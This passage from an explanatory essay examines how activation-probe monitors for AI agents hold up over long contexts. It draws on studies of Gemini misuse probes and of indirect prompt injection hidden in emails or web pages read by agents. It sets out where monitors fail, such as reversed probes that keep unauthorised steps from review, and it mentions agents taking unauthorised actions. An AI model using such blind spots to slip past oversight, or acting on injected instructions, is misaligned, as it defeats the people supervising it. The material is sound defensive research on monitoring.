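These losses don't show that any feature changed its meaning. When an attack comes at the start of a prompt, Gemini processes it before the code that follows, so the activations at the harmful tokens should be the same as in a short prompt. Neither meaning drift nor a shift in the activations can then explain a miss. The averaging linear probe missed 99.1% of all long attacks, so it must have missed nearly all of the ones at the start too, unless they made up a tiny share of the test.

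The linear probe with a moving average points the same way. Kramár and colleagues trained it exactly like the averaging probe and changed the pooling only afterwards. The moving average is

m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_{t−1}

and the highest m_t becomes the prompt's score. This change reduced misses on long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%. Some of the improvement comes from a greater readiness to fire, because false alarms on long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. But a probe that flags 98% of attacks and 14% of harmless prompts is still responding to attacks.

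Shifted activations could account for some of the remaining errors, since a cut-off chosen on short prompts would cause false alarms if scores rose uniformly on long ones. To separate these causes, researchers could place the same harmful passage after different amounts of text and compare the scores on the passage's tokens.

The study also doesn't test the conditions in which drift seems most likely, because the unrelated code around a request doesn't redefine any words or give the model a new role. The probes read only the prompts, and Kramár and colleagues didn't investigate whether a monitor could flag a model's own output partway through.

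### A prompt injection hundreds of tokens later

Luo and colleagues used their Persistent SAEs to study how long a warning sign stays readable. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email or web page. The agent may continue for hundreds of tokens before acting on the instruction.

The researchers took records of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct working in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Only some records contained an injection. Of those, they kept only the ones where the attack failed, because a monitor could otherwise detect the harmful action, such as a money transfer, without recognising the injection. They then ran each record through a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and analysed its activations.

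They trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text and applied it, without retraining, at several points up to 350 tokens later. They did this separately for the raw activations and for different sets of features, including the slowest 1% (164 features) and the fastest 50% (8,192 features) of a Persistent SAE.

The fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signals at the injection itself. Further on, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. Luo and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't list them, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

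They also tested whether the monitor model used this information. At each distance they asked it whether the record should be flagged, shifted the model's activation by 10% of its length along the direction found at the injection, and measured the change in the model's preference for "yes" over "no". The direction from the slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at all distances. The directions from standard SAEs had small or negative effects.

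The fading accuracy of the other features isn't clear evidence of meaning drift. If a feature means "this text contains an injected instruction", it should stop firing when that text ends. Its silence after that counts as wrong only under the broader label "this record contained an injection earlier". A negative steering effect would be more interesting if it had started positive and later reversed, but a negative effect alone could also mean that the direction never worked as intended.

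A Persistent SAE's built-in decay explains only part of what the slow features retain. The slowest feature that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma keeps 1.4% of its state after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350. At long distances, most of the signal probably comes from slow features that fire again because the monitor model's activations still reflect the injection. Luo and colleagues suggest that both the retained state and the repeated firing contribute.

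For many purposes, it is simpler for a monitor to store an alarm for the rest of the task once a fast feature detects the injection. A lasting internal signal is more useful when the early evidence is too weak to raise an alarm by itself. Even then, 350 tokens is short compared with a task of 1,000 steps, and the study doesn't show how the signal affects the agent.

### Keeping a monitor reliable

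The most obvious response is to train the monitor on long episodes. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long prompts, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, but the share of multi-turn attacks it missed fell only from 35.9% to 29.3%. Training also cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations no longer fitted into the chips' memory. Variety in the training episodes probably matters as much as their length. The direction that Lampinen and colleagues trained on opposite-day examples still reversed in other kinds of conversation, so training would have to include episodes in which the agent takes on roles, words are redefined or the task changes.

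Scheduled reference questions can reveal a failure while the agent is still working. With 20 questions, two possible answers to each and a check every 100 steps, an episode of 1,000 steps needs 400 short readings on discarded copies. If the check at step 400 passes and the one at step 500 fails, every reading between them is in doubt, and another monitor should review those steps. Fixed intervals can also miss brief changes, such as the swings with each speaker in the two-sided argument, so it makes sense to add a check after any event that might change a feature's meaning, such as a new instruction or a summary that replaces earlier text.

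Re-fitting by phase means fitting a separate probe for each phase, such as planning, writing code or deployment. In the invented episode, a probe fitted on the second half would correct either reversal. Getting enough labelled examples is difficult. With ten unauthorised steps in the second half of each episode, collecting 200 examples of them takes 20 episodes, and most real agents would misbehave far less often. Each probe also needs its own cut-off, and if the monitor misidentifies the current phase, it will use the wrong probe.

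Using several monitors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two monitors that each miss 10% of unauthorised steps will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but if a change of role reverses the readings of both, the second adds nothing. Probes trained on the same examples at neighbouring layers are likely to fail together. A probe is better paired with a monitor that reads the agent's actions, or with a different model that reads the transcript.

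The second reading could also come from the same model in a different context. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect when a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's original computations, and others used the same model's computations as it processed an altered version of the text, which was paraphrased, put into a single user message or preceded by a note that it was a replay.

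The monitors with access to the original computations did best, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. Their advantage was larger when a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour. The tasks were short and had only two possible answers, so the result may not carry over to long episodes. If it does, a team could have the model read the episode as a document and lose little accuracy. If the role explanation is right, this might also avoid a reversal, because the model would no longer be speaking as the character, but no one seems to have tested that.

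Combining a probe with a language model also saves money. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high, and passed the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination passed on about 8% of prompts and made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

This arrangement doesn't protect against a reversed probe, because the probe's wrong scores can be extreme. In the low-scoring reversal above, nine unauthorised steps score −8, so the system would treat them as clearly harmless and never pass them to the language model. Sending it a random sample of confident cases would help. If the sample contained 5% of all steps, it would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten late unauthorised steps. Over many episodes, such samples would also show how often the probe misses unauthorised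 steps.

Finally, developers can limit how long they trust a fixed label. If they have tested a probe only on episodes of up to 500 steps, they could require approval from step 501 onward for any action that is hard to undo, until the probe passes a new check. They should also trust the label only for the kinds of task, language and instructions they tested, because in the coding session that Ding and colleagues studied, the change in the models' answers often appeared at the first point tested.

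### When a fixed monitor may be enough

There is a good case against building all of this for every monitor. Many concepts appear to stay stable. In the chakras conversation, the truth direction kept working on basic science while failing on the conversation's topic, and steering towards concepts such as islands still worked after 20 turns. Each extra component also costs money and can fail. A probe re-fitted on a few unusual examples could easily be worse than the one it replaces.

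The Gemini probes show that a fixed monitor can perform nearly as well as a language model judge. The rolling attention probe had an error of 2.6%, weighted by the seriousness of each kind of mistake, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Google drew on these findings in using such probes in its public Gemini products. The largest improvement on long prompts came from better pooling, which didn't require tracking changes in meaning.

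A fixed monitor should still have to pass tests on steps from late in long episodes, with enough unauthorised steps among them to make the result informative. If it catches all of 30 late unauthorised steps, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all of 300, the limit falls to about 1%. These figures assume the cases are independent, so the steps should come from many different episodes.

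How much testing is worthwhile depends on the concept. A request to break into a server is still a request to break into a server after a million tokens of unrelated code, but whether a step is authorised can depend on something the user said an hour ago. A monitor for authorisation therefore requires much stronger evidence that its label will still be correct later in the task.
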